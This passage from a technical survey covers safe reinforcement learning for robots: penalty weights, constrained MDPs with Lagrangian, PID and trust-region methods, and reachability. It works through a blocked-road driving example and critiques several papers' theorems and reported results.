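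The robot also switches to another destination that the instruction permits if it doesn't reach the first in time. The limit for each destination is somewhat longer than the slowest successful run took at the end of training. In one test, the instruction was to reach either a spot that was both blue and green or a magenta region, without touching yellow first. No blue region overlapped a green one. The alternative methods got stuck looking for the overlap, but this robot timed out and went to magenta.

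The robot still never breaks a rule on purpose. It can switch only to destinations that the instruction already allows, and when none remain, the method returns failure, as the planners before 2013 did. On the blocked road with the detour closed, the robot would try the permitted routes and then report that it couldn't get through. Guo and colleagues note that failure doesn't prove the task impossible, because handling one destination at a time can lead the robot into a dead end that it could have avoided by planning further ahead. Manganaris and colleagues describe a similar problem with their method, ACQL, which is also limited to the current set of destinations.

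Other methods are stricter and apply the rules during training. Cai and Vasile (2021), in *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, correct unsafe actions while the robot learns. Their method needs most of the equations of motion and learns only an unknown disturbance. They also assume that some policy can complete the task and that the task never conflicts with the safety rules. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) requires the robot to satisfy its specification in every training episode, even when the specification involves moving targets. It relies on a simple model of motion with known limits on disturbances and on the targets' speed. The 2022 method needs none of this knowledge, but its robot learns about obstacles by hitting them. Cai and colleagues leave safety during training to future work.

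A survey of the field suggests that little work exists on learning from impossible specifications. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) credit work led by Cai with dropping the assumption that the robot can satisfy its specification. They also mention a 2018 method by Cho and Oh that learns from expert behaviour how far to satisfy each of a series of prioritised rules. They do not list impossible specifications among their directions for future research.

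The survey also describes work by Yang and colleagues (2022), who showed that for all but the simplest temporal-logic tasks, no learning algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour after any finite number of interactions with the world. The theorems about soft rules establish which policy is best under a given reward, but a robot with limited training time may not find it.

The 2026 survey does recommend research on combining temporal-logic rules with an ordinary reward. Its example is a robot that must keep returning to its charging station. With no other aim, the robot can satisfy the rule by never leaving the station. A reward for collecting objects gives it a reason to leave, but it then has to weigh that reward against the rule.

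## Penalising violations in the reward

The simplest way to make a learning robot weigh its task against its rules is to put both into one number. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward for every violation:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − w · c(s, a)

This is the weighted sum from the blocked-road example, with w as the penalty weight. Any ordinary learning algorithm can maximise the sum of r′.

### Weights for the blocked road

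With a penalty of w per second, the sidewalk route scores 75 − 2w, the oncoming lane 70 − 6w, the detour 10 and waiting −100. The oncoming lane always scores less than the sidewalk, so the car never takes it. If the detour is open, the car uses the sidewalk until w exceeds 32.5, when 75 − 2w falls below 10. If the detour is closed, the car waits forever once w exceeds 87.5, because 75 − 2w is then below −100.

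Any weight between 32.5 and 87.5 produces "task first" behaviour on this street, but not on every street. Suppose another street has no detour, and the quickest way past some roadworks takes 33 seconds, 10 of them on the sidewalk. That route scores 67 − 10w, so the car waits once w exceeds 16.7. A weight of 50, which works on the first street, leaves the car waiting at the roadworks. A weight of 10 gets the car past the roadworks, but on the first street the car then drives on the sidewalk even when the detour is open. No single weight produces "task first" behaviour on both streets, which is one reason other methods adjust the weight during training or give safety strict priority.

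The thresholds also depend on details unrelated to safety. If the episode lasted 1,000 seconds instead of 100, waiting would score −1,000, and the car would wait only if w exceeded 537.5. Without a time limit or discounting, no finite penalty would make the car wait.

### The Minmax penalty

These thresholds are easy to compute from a table of options, but a learning robot has no such table. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) look for a penalty that guarantees safety whatever the task rewards are. They assume that reaching an unsafe state ends the episode, and they define a safe policy as one that minimises the chance of this happening. That chance may not be zero, since a robot on slippery ground can fall even with the safest policy. The Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that makes the reward-maximising policy safe for every possible task reward.

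Its size depends on two properties of the robot's surroundings:

- The controllability C is the smallest nonzero difference between two policies in their chance of reaching an unsafe state, measured from the state where they differ most.
- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before the episode ends, among policies that are certain to end it.

If task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the original 2023 formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state is

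min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C }

Roughly, an unsafe policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) · D in task reward over a safe one, but its probability of receiving the penalty is higher by at least C. The penalty times C therefore has to exceed the largest possible gain.

According to the original theorem, if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below the formula's value, the best policy is safe for every task reward. If it is above that value, the best policy is unsafe for every task reward.

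### Testing the theorem on four states

We can test both halves on a chain of four states: a start, a halfway point, a goal and an unsafe state. The robot can walk to the goal in two moves without risk, or jump, which takes it straight to the goal 90% of the time and into the unsafe state 10% of the time. Every move earns −1, unless it ends in the unsafe state, in which case it earns −p. After the episode ends the robot earns 0, so R_min is −1 and R_max is 0.

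Walking takes two steps, so D = 2. The two policies differ by 0.1 in their chance of failure, so C = 0.1. The formula gives (−1 − 0) · 2 / 0.1 = −20.

| Policy | Chance of failure | Return | p = 5 | p = 12 | p = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0% | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Jump | 10% | −0.9 − 0.1p | −1.4 | −2.1 | −3.0 |

Walking is the better policy when p exceeds 11. According to the second half of the theorem, any p below 20 produces an unsafe policy, which is false for values between 11 and 20. The threshold of 20 is right only in the worst case, where a successful jump would earn 0 instead of −1. Jumping would then return −0.1p, so p would have to exceed 20. A penalty below the formula's threshold is therefore unsafe for some task rewards, but not all.

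The first half holds if the range of rewards includes zero, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the designer leaves out the 0 that follows the end of the episode and sets both R_min and R_max to −1. The formula then gives −1, so p = 2 should be more than enough. But jumping returns −1.1 and walking returns −2, so the robot jumps. The proof treats R_max · D as an upper limit on the return, but when R_max is negative, a short episode earns more than a long one and can exceed that limit.

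The 2024 version no longer gives an exact formula for the Minmax penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues now give only lower and upper bounds, and state that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

### Estimating the penalty from learned values

In practice the robot estimates a penalty while it learns the task. Most learning algorithms already estimate the value of each state, meaning the return the robot can expect from there. The method adds three steps:

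1. Record the lowest and the highest state value estimated so far.
2. Set the penalty to the difference between them.
3. Whenever the robot enters an unsafe state, replace the task reward with minus this penalty before updating the policy.

Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep this rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and point out that it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

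The method uses the difference between the two values in place of (R_max − R_min) · D, so the estimate leaves out the division by C. This omission makes the method fail on the four-state chain. The robot can always walk, so once its estimates are accurate, every state's value is between −2 and 0. The penalty therefore can't exceed 2, but it must be above 11 to stop the robot from jumping.

The penalty also affects the values used to calculate it. A state where the robot often ends up in danger has a low value, which raises the penalty and partly makes up for leaving out C. But if failure on the next step is certain in some state, that state's value is minus the penalty. As long as the highest value is positive, each new estimate of the penalty is then larger than the last, and the rule doesn't limit this growth.

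### Lava and Safety Gym

The first tests used a small grid on which the robot had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The robot had a 25% chance of slipping, and the researchers averaged results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each. Small fixed penalties produced policies that led the robot into the lava, while large ones slowed convergence. The learned penalty struck a good balance between avoiding the lava and converging quickly.

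The researchers then varied the chance of slipping from 0 to 50%. Without slips, a fairly small penalty was enough to minimise failures. As slips became more common, the learned penalty grew and the robot took a longer, safer route. Failures still became more frequent, because the robot started next to the lava.

A harder test used a version of Safety Gym's point-robot navigation task in which touching a hazard ended the episode. The researchers added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared it with plain TRPO and two methods that limit expected cost, TRPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), both with a limit of zero. The three baselines earned high returns but failed often. Their episodes were short, which suggests the robots rushed towards the goal, collecting reward for progress, and then collided with something. The learned penalty greatly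 reduced the failure rate. It also lowered the return, but the robot could still complete the task.

In the original version of the task, a robot that touches a hazard carries on, so the theory no longer applies. The learned penalty still led to fewer violations during training than the baselines, which now had the usual limit of 25. But the robot struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. This weakness matters for minimum-violation control, where a robot continues its task after breaking a rule, as a car does after driving onto a sidewalk. The theory also treats all unsafe states as equally bad. The researchers suggest smaller penalties for lesser harms, such as breaking a vase, as future work.

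### When a violation becomes unavoidable

A car can become unable to stop in time several steps before it hits a pedestrian, so the penalty for the collision has to be large enough to influence decisions made before that point. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calculates how large the penalty must be, assuming that a violation happens within H steps of becoming unavoidable. For a car, H is roughly the number of steps it takes to brake to a stop.

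In their model, a robot that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives −K at every step. An action that makes a violation unavoidable can earn at most R_max for H steps and −K from then on. A safe action leads to a return of at least R_min per step forever. With a discount factor γ, the safe action is better if

[ R_max(1 − γᴴ) − Kγᴴ ] / (1 − γ) < R_min / (1 − γ)

which rearranges to

K > (R_max − R_min) / γᴴ − R_max

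For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the required penalty grows quickly with H. The last column gives the single penalty equivalent to receiving −K forever.

| Steps until the violation, H | Penalty per step, K | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,000 |

The result assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random motion. In it, an action counts as dangerous if the chance of an eventual violation is at least p, and a dangerous action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula works only if qγᴴ is greater than p, but they also state that q can't exceed p, which would make that condition impossible to meet. The extension can therefore help only if q can in fact exceed p, which requires a clear gap between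 the risks of safe and dangerous actions.

Their algorithm, SMBPO, learns a model of the robot's motion and predicts 10 steps ahead, so it can penalise a predicted violation before the robot commits it. It sets K from the rewards seen so far. On four simulated running robots, it earned returns similar to or better than those of four methods that didn't learn a model, with far fewer violations. In theory, the algorithm should use the worst of several predictions, but the researchers used the average because the worst case made the robot too cautious to explore.

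Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove a closely related result in *Safe Value Functions* (2021). If a violation always occurs within a bounded time of becoming unavoidable, any penalty above some finite threshold makes every best policy both safe and as good at the task as any safe policy can be. Their threshold also grows exponentially with the time to failure, so a robot with a short planning horizon needs a very large penalty.

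Both proofs concern a robot that can avoid all violations. The car can do this on the blocked road by waiting, so a large enough penalty produces "violations first" behaviour there. Massiani and colleagues also show that a fixed penalty works poorly for a limit above zero. Suppose the detour is open and the designer allows an average of 1 second on the sidewalk per trip, so the car may use the sidewalk on half its trips. The best policy always uses the sidewalk when w is below 32.5 and never does when w is above 32.5. At exactly 32.5 both routes score 10, so every mixture of them is equally good and the reward doesn't favour using the sidewalk on half the trips.

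### Penalties that keep the robot from its task

In theory, then, a penalty can be too small but not too large. In training, large penalties cause problems that the proofs leave out. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that they can cause poor exploration, and *CSPO* (2026) adds that they make learning updates noisier and behaviour overly conservative. When Thomas and colleagues fixed K by hand, larger values led to far fewer violations but slower gains in reward.

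At the extreme, the robot learns to do nothing. *RLVP* (2026), whose tasks include completing proofs rather than moving a robot, tested penalties without any reward for finishing the task. Success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid penalties was to stop acting.

Raising the penalty can also have almost no effect. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth breaks a rule, the eighth gets a standardised score of −2.65 whether the penalty is 10 or 80. When Dong and colleagues multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8, most episodes with a hidden danger still ended in a violation. A robot trained with the same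 standardisation would have the same problem.

The most direct evidence that early penalties discourage exploration comes from *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* by Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025). They trained a standard deep-learning algorithm to cross a small grid island to a goal. Stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the episode. The positions of the start, goal and water varied across four layouts, so memorising one route wasn't enough.

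After its early failures, the algorithm assigned low values to every cell, including those far from the water. The simulated robot soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended at 100 steps. It avoided the water but didn't reliably reach the goal. The researchers then added the distance to the nearest water as an input. With this input, the algorithm learned low values for cells beside the water and high values for cells further away, and the robot explored more of the island and learned the best route.

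A similar effect appeared in a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen without dropping it. The researchers trained it with CPO under increasingly strict limits on drops, which they regard as equivalent to heavier penalties. Stricter limits reduced drops but worsened performance. At a limit of 0.01 drops per episode, the hand didn't move at all.

Resetting the network partway through training is a known remedy for the lasting influence of early experience. On the island, resetting caused many more failures and little improvement because it also erased what the robot had learned about the water.

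Mani and colleagues instead train a second network to predict how soon a violation is likely. After each episode, the software labels every state with the number of steps that remained before the next violation, or with a maximum value if no violation followed. The network predicts a probability for each range of steps, and the policy receives this prediction as an extra input. The reward and the allowed actions stay the same. The labels come from recent experience with several versions of the policy, which worked better than using experience from the current version alone.

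The researchers added this network to several existing methods. With CPO, the results on two of the tasks were:

| Test | Measure | CPO alone | CPO with the extra network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Robot hand | Drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate | 9% | 47% |
| Driving in traffic | Total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |

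Performance and safety both improved, so at least some of the original caution was unnecessary. But the driving result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points over five runs. With another method, TRPO-PID, the success rate rose only from 8% to 12%. The remedy also still requires tolerating some violations. The researchers set the hand's limit at 0.1 drops per episode because it learned nothing about the task with a limit of zero.

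These comparisons used methods that limit or budget violations, not fixed penalties. The island experiment used a fixed penalty, but the researchers supplied the true distance to the water instead of a learned prediction. So there is only indirect evidence that a learned prediction helps with a fixed penalty.

The prediction also covers only the near future, 40 or 80 steps in these tests. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe place. The entrance is already dangerous, but the network would rate it as safe because the violation is too many steps away. The network also does not distinguish between degrees of harm.

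## Setting a budget for violations

On the blocked road, no fixed penalty can keep the car's time on the sidewalk to an average of 1 second per trip. Instead, the designer can state that limit and let the learning algorithm search for the penalty's weight.

The standard model for this is the constrained MDP, which adds a cost function and a limit d, the violation budget, to an ordinary MDP. The aim is to

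maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the policy's expected return and J_c(π) its expected total cost. A designer with several rules can give each its own cost and limit.

Most algorithms start from the Lagrangian, which puts return and cost into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that can't be negative. While λ stays fixed, the algorithm learns as it would with a fixed penalty. The multiplier then changes according to how far the policy's cost is from the limit:

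λ ← max{ 0, λ + α · (J_c(π) − d) }

Here α is a step size. λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of a violation. A high λ at the solution means the robot gives up a lot of reward to stay within the limit.

### Half the trips on the sidewalk

Suppose the detour is open, the budget is 1 expected second of violation, and the car may choose its route at random. If it takes the sidewalk with probability p and the detour otherwise, its expected violation is 2p seconds and its expected return is 75p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 65p. The budget limits p to at most ½, so the best policy takes each route half the time, for an expected return of 42.5. The oncoming lane is a worse use of the budget because it gains only 10 points over the detour per second of violation, compared with 32.5 for the sidewalk.

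The matching multiplier is also 32.5. With this value, the sidewalk scores 75 − 65 = 10, the same as the detour. The Lagrangian is 10 + 32.5 = 42.5 for either route, which equals the best return within the budget. Any other multiplier gives the Lagrangian a higher maximum over the routes, so an algorithm can find the right multiplier by minimizing this maximum.

Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to choose at random, and they connect this with having several limits. In the blocked-road example, the best policy chooses at random even though there is only one limit. If the car had to commit to a single route, it would have to take the detour every time and earn 10.

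The best policy still drives on the sidewalk on half of its trips, even though a clean route is open on every one. This happens even when learning succeeds, because λ keeps falling while the policy has budget left, until either more violations become worthwhile or λ reaches zero. At the solution, the car has therefore used its whole budget unless further violations would gain it nothing.

When the detour is closed, a car with the same budget takes the sidewalk on half its trips and waits behind the stalled vehicle on the rest, for an average return of −12.5.

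A budget can produce "task first" behaviour only if the designer sets it at exactly the right level. Suppose the detour is closed on one day in ten, and the car knows when it is closed. To arrive every day, the car needs 2 seconds on the sidewalk on each closed day, which averages 0.2 seconds per day. With a budget of 0.2, the best policy uses the sidewalk only on closed days, because each second of violation gains 87.5 points on those days and 32.5 on other days. With a budget of 1, the car also drives on the sidewalk on 44% of the days when the detour is open. With a budget of 0.1, it waits forever on half the closed days. To choose 0.2, the designer would have to know in advance how often the detour will be closed.

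### Why the multiplier swings

An algorithm that always picks the single best route can't settle on the half-and-half policy. Suppose λ starts at 30 and α is 1. The sidewalk is 1 second over budget, so λ rises by 1 per update until it reaches 33. The car then switches to the detour, which is 1 second under budget, and λ drops to 32. The car switches back, and the cycle repeats. The average violation over many updates is 1 second, as intended, but every policy either exceeds the limit or earns only 10. The designer gets whichever policy is in use when training stops.

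Delay makes the swings wider. If the car's route depends on the value λ had three updates earlier, λ moves between 29 and 36, and the car spends seven updates in a row on the sidewalk and then seven on the detour.

A neural network can learn a probability instead of a single route, but that doesn't cure the problem. Suppose p changes in proportion to the sidewalk's advantage over the detour at the current price, and λ in proportion to the excess cost:

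p′ = a · (65 − 2λ), λ′ = b · (2p − 1)

The primes mean rates of change, and a and b are learning speeds. Combining the equations gives p″ = −4ab · (p − ½), which also describes a weight on a frictionless spring. Unless p starts at ½ and λ at 32.5, they keep circling those values without settling there.

PPO-Lagrangian, the most common algorithm of this kind, works in rounds called epochs:

1. Run the current policy and record rewards and costs.
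2. Estimate how much each action raised or lowered the later reward and the later cost, compared with the policy's average.
3. Make actions more likely if their effect on reward minus λ times their effect on cost is positive, keeping the change to the policy small.
4. Update λ from the average cost of the recorded episodes.

In the tests that *CSPO* reports, training lasts 500 epochs of 20,000 time steps each. The policy goes through several rounds of small changes in each epoch while the multiplier changes once, so the multiplier lags behind the behaviour it is meant to correct. In these tests, starting PPO-Lagrangian with a high multiplier often led to overcautious policies, and starting with a low one could lead to long periods over the limit.

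### Adding friction

The swings are an old problem in control engineering, and so is the remedy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the standard update is a form of integral control, in which λ depends on the running total of past excesses. They turned it into a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller by adding two terms:

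λ = max{ 0, K_P · (current excess) + K_I · (sum of past excesses) + K_D · (latest change in the excess) }

The proportional term adds −4aK_P · p′ to the spring equation. Like friction, this opposes any movement of p, so the swings die out. The derivative term raises the penalty when violations start to increase, even if they are still below the limit. The method set a record on Safety Gym.

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the running total grows rapidly if the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe, and replaces it with a weighted average. After ten updates with an excess of 40 each, the total would be 400, while the average can't exceed 40. But once the cost is back at the limit, the average decays to zero, and so does the price. The blocked road needs a price of 32.5 to keep the car at half its trips, so the policy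 has to stay somewhat over the limit to sustain that price.

Recent comparisons are less favourable to PID control. In the *CSPO* tests, it got back to the limit faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of nine tasks, but earned far less reward on all four navigation tasks. When a simple point robot had to reach a goal, for example, PID control earned 6.4, against 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

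Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, considers only policies that differ slightly from the current one, which make up the trust region. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. It doesn't carry a penalty weight over from one update to the next. CPO treats return and cost as approximately linear within the trust region, which turns the search into a small problem with a known solution.

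If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a recovery step in the direction that reduces cost fastest, going as far as the trust region allows.

Suppose the car on the blocked road starts at p = 0.9 and each update can change p by at most 0.1. The nearest acceptable policy, p = 0.5, is more than one update away, so CPO takes recovery steps to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The next update can reach p = 0.5, and CPO moves there and stays because it has the highest return of the acceptable policies.

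This example uses the exact cost of every policy. On a real task, CPO has to estimate costs from samples, and straight lines are only approximately right. In the *CSPO* tests, with a cost limit of 25, CPO finished at 25.0 on one navigation task and at 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3 on the others. Approximating the trust region also requires computationally heavy matrix calculations. A more serious weakness is that CPO can spend most of its training in recovery when the limit is zero.

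### CSPO and faster recovery

CSPO keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a temporary surcharge while the policy is over the limit. The surcharge is

f · (excess cost) / (slope of the cost)²

where f is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the designer picks, and the slope measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy. Where the cost responds strongly, a small change is enough to get back under the limit, and a large one would overshoot.

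On the blocked road, the excess is 2p − 1 and the slope is 2. At p = 0.75 the excess is 0.5, so with f = 1 the surcharge is 0.125. With a step size of 1, the surcharge alone would lower p by 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 in a single update, putting the car exactly on budget.

The surcharge is zero when the cost is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the problem. It has less effect near the limit. The paper proves that a small enough step reduces the excess only if the excess is above a threshold, which grows as f shrinks. Below the threshold, the reward can influence the step more than the surcharge does.

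The paper also introduces three measures of how a method behaves during training:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs with an average cost above the limit, not counting the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of such a period until the cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it.

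"Violation" here means exceeding the budget. An epoch in which the robot breaks a rule 24 times per episode counts as safe.

The researchers compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each five times. The table has results for three tasks, again with a limit of 25.

| Task | Method | Return | Cost | Epochs to recover | Epochs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
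| Point robot, reach a goal | CSPO | 23.8 | 23.7 | 3.1 | 66 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8 | 22.0 | 7.1 | 112 |
| | PID | 6.4 | 25.1 | 6.5 | 144 |
| Car, press buttons | CSPO | 0.70 | 23.4 | 4.5 | 116 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.52 | 25.8 | 11.8 | 214 |
| | PID | −1.36 | 32.7 | 12.3 | 108 |
| Four-legged "Ant", run | CSPO | 3,232 | 24.5 | 5.2 | 123 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134 | 24.3 | 14.0 | 122 |
| | PID | 3,190 | 25.3 | 8.9 | 135 |

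The paper labels the last column only as the number of violations. Each violation must be a single epoch, because 112 separate periods averaging seven epochs each wouldn't fit into a run of 500 epochs.

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, but it didn't always spend fewer epochs over the limit. The two were level on this count for the Ant, and when the point robot had to press buttons, CSPO was over the limit in 104 epochs and PPO-Lagrangian in 83. APPO, an older method that adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier, recovered faster than CSPO on three of the running tasks.

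The text describes CSPO's returns on the running tasks as consistently the best, but the reported results contradict this. With the two-legged HalfCheetah, CSPO earned 2,008, while three other methods stayed within the limit and earned between 2,749 and 2,871.

Reward preservation does little to distinguish the methods. It was between 0.98 and 1.01 for every method tested on the point robot's goal task. It varied more on some tasks, such as the one where the car had to press buttons, but returns there were so close to zero that the ratio was unstable.

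CSPO also needs some tuning. The researchers set f to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running. A version that adjusts f automatically kept to the limit about as well but didn't consistently get more reward.

### A reward for staying inside the limit

The standard multiplier falls whenever the cost is below the limit, which draws the policy back towards the edge. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed weight w instead, and give the robot a small incentive to stay inside. If x is the cost minus the limit, their method, IP3O, subtracts from the objective

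- w · x, if x is zero or more;
- w · b · (e^(x/b) − 1), if x is negative.

The lower expression is negative, so subtracting it adds a bonus. The bonus grows as the cost falls further below the limit, but it can't exceed w · b. Without this ceiling, the robot could get more reward by staying far from every hazard than by doing its task. The constant b also determines how quickly the incentive fades. With b = 0.5, the incentive to reduce the cost further drops from full strength at the limit to 14% one unit below it.

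The paper's main theorem is that IP3O has the same solutions as the constrained MDP if w is at least as large as the correct multiplier. The blocked road is a counterexample. Its correct multiplier is 32.5, so w = 40 should be enough, but with b = 1 the best policy under IP3O takes the sidewalk on about 40% of trips. It uses 0.79 seconds of the budget and earns 35.8, less than the 42.5 that the budget allows. The proof relies on the assumption that the bonus is never larger than the correct multiplier times the unused budget, which is false just inside the limit whenever w is larger than that multiplier. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the incentive restricts the achievable return, and they derive a bound on the error.

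For a designer who wants few violations, it doesn't matter if some of the budget goes unused. A weight that is too small is worse, because with w = 20, the value in the published tests, the car would take the sidewalk on every trip. As with any fixed penalty, the designer still has to guess how large the correct multiplier is.

Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on three groups of simulated tasks with a limit of 25. IP3O had the lowest total excess over the limit on running tasks (b = 0.5) and on a group of tasks in another simulator (b = 1). On Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks (b = 0.1), its returns were competitive or better, but the policy often exceeded the limit. When they varied b on two running tasks, 0.1 again brought higher returns but frequent excesses, while values above 0.5 improved safety little further.

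### A separate price for every state

All the methods so far penalize a violation equally wherever it happens and limit only the average. A policy can therefore offset a dangerous situation with many harmless ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a uniform penalty makes robots too cautious in safe places and leaves them unsafe in hazardous ones. They set a limit for every state instead. If F(s) is the expected discounted number of unsafe steps from state s onward, the strict form of this limit is F(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state.

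Each state then needs its own multiplier, and a neural network supplies them. Earlier researchers had tried this and found that training oscillated badly. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. A network generalises, so raising the multiplier at an obstacle also raises it in safe places nearby. And as the policy changes, the robot visits different states, so the network can lose the multipliers it had learned for hazards the robot no longer meets.

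Their remedy has two parts. They add a quadratic penalty that responds to an excess immediately, before the multipliers have caught up. They also stop nudging the network's parameters directly. Instead, they compute the multiplier each state should have next,

max{ 0, λ(s) + ρ · F(s) }

where ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty, and train the network to reproduce these values. The network updates once for every 200 policy updates.

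When the researchers put the results from eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks on a common scale, the method had the highest overall return and the lowest overall violation score of eight methods. The oscillations increased when the researchers went back to nudging the parameters. The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot's speed rose, they increased around obstacles, where the robot would need more room to brake, and decreased inside them, because a fast robot leaves sooner. A multiplier network without the remedy rated almost the whole area as dangerous at high speed.

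The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that the resulting policies are optimal, but the proof assumes that return and cost have a convex structure, which they generally lack when neural networks represent the policies. The strict requirement is also impossible to meet if a violation is unavoidable from some starting state. For a car that starts on the sidewalk, F(s) is positive under every policy, so the target for that state's multiplier would grow with each update and never converge.

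### Is 25 a safety requirement?

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), whose method in *SB-TRPO* aims for no violations, object to the usual limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode because it mixes up the problem statement with a setting of the algorithm. If an unsafe step represents a collision with a person, no positive limit is acceptable, and choosing 25 over 15 is tuning.

They support this by training several older methods with limits of 0 and 15. The results for CPO on four tasks are below. "Safe return" is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

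| Task | Episodes without a violation, limit 0 | Limit 15 | Safe return, limit 0 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, drive in a circle | 99% | 54% | 0.96 | 8.3 |
| Point robot, push a box | 77% | 61% | −1.2 | 0.24 |
| Point robot, reach a goal | 86% | 69% | −1.3 | 0.29 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 99% | 0.1% | −3.8 | 0.001 |

The swimming robot used its allowance in nearly every episode, even though it could keep to the speed limit almost all the time without one. This is the same planned rule-breaking as in the blocked road example.

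Wagner and colleagues also write that the higher limit made the easier tasks less safe without much gain in reward. The car driving in a circle is an exception. CPO had barely learned this task with a limit of zero, but with the higher limit its safe return rose more than eightfold, even though almost half its episodes counted as zero. A positive limit can thus help an algorithm learn, which supports the critics' view of it as a tuning knob and explains why researchers keep using one.

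The multiplier update is another reason to set the limit above zero. Costs are never negative, so with a limit of zero the multiplier can rise but never fall, and if it rises too far early on, it stays too high. Zhang and colleagues, who criticise budgets for tolerating unsafe states, relaxed their own limit from 0 to 0.1 in the experiments to avoid overcautious policies. The relaxed limit, which they call a "tunable tolerance threshold", allows roughly a 10% chance of one unsafe step in the immediate future.

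A budget is the right aim for some costs. Wagner and colleagues accept positive limits on wear and resource use, and give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. Wear fits the constrained MDP well, because it adds up over many trips and its average determines how soon a part needs replacing. Battery use fits less well. A robot that needs 60% of its charge on half its missions and 130% on the other half averages 95%, which is within the budget, but it runs out of power on half its missions.

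## Making fewest violations the first goal of learning

With the detour open and a budget of 1 second, the car drives on the sidewalk on half its trips, even though a route without violations is always available. Under "violations first" it would never do so, because return only decides between policies with the lowest possible violation. A learning robot has to find out what that lowest violation is and which states make some violation certain, since it may already be in one of them.

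### Safe now, and able to stay safe

Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed and an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, it is not yet breaking any rule, but it can't avoid a crash.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sets of states. The safe set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The feasible set contains only the states from which some policy can avoid every future violation. For the braking car, the feasible states are those in which the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/10.

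Each policy also has its own feasible set, which can be smaller. A car doing 20 metres per second can still stop when the obstacle is 50 metres away, but a policy that only brakes at half force needs 80 metres and crashes. A learner that judged feasibility by this policy would wrongly treat the state as infeasible.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested whether a robot can learn this boundary. A simulated car approached a stationary obstacle, and the task cost covered braking effort, jerky braking and speed. The learned boundary closely followed the true one, except in regions the car had seldom visited. The paper's method, CCPO, stopped the car in time from all 15 starting states, with an average task cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped it in time, but its task cost was 39% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian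 and P3O each failed to stop it in time from at least one starting state.

### Minimising the worst violation

The method of Yu and colleagues, RCRL, needs a function h(s) that measures the violation in state s, for example in metres over a line. A value of zero or less means that the robot is keeping the rule. The worst violation from state s onward is

V_h(s) = max{ h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … }, with s₀ = s

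The robot can learn V_h(s) one step at a time, because V_h(s) = max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }, where s′ is the next state. ACQL uses the same idea with the sign reversed.

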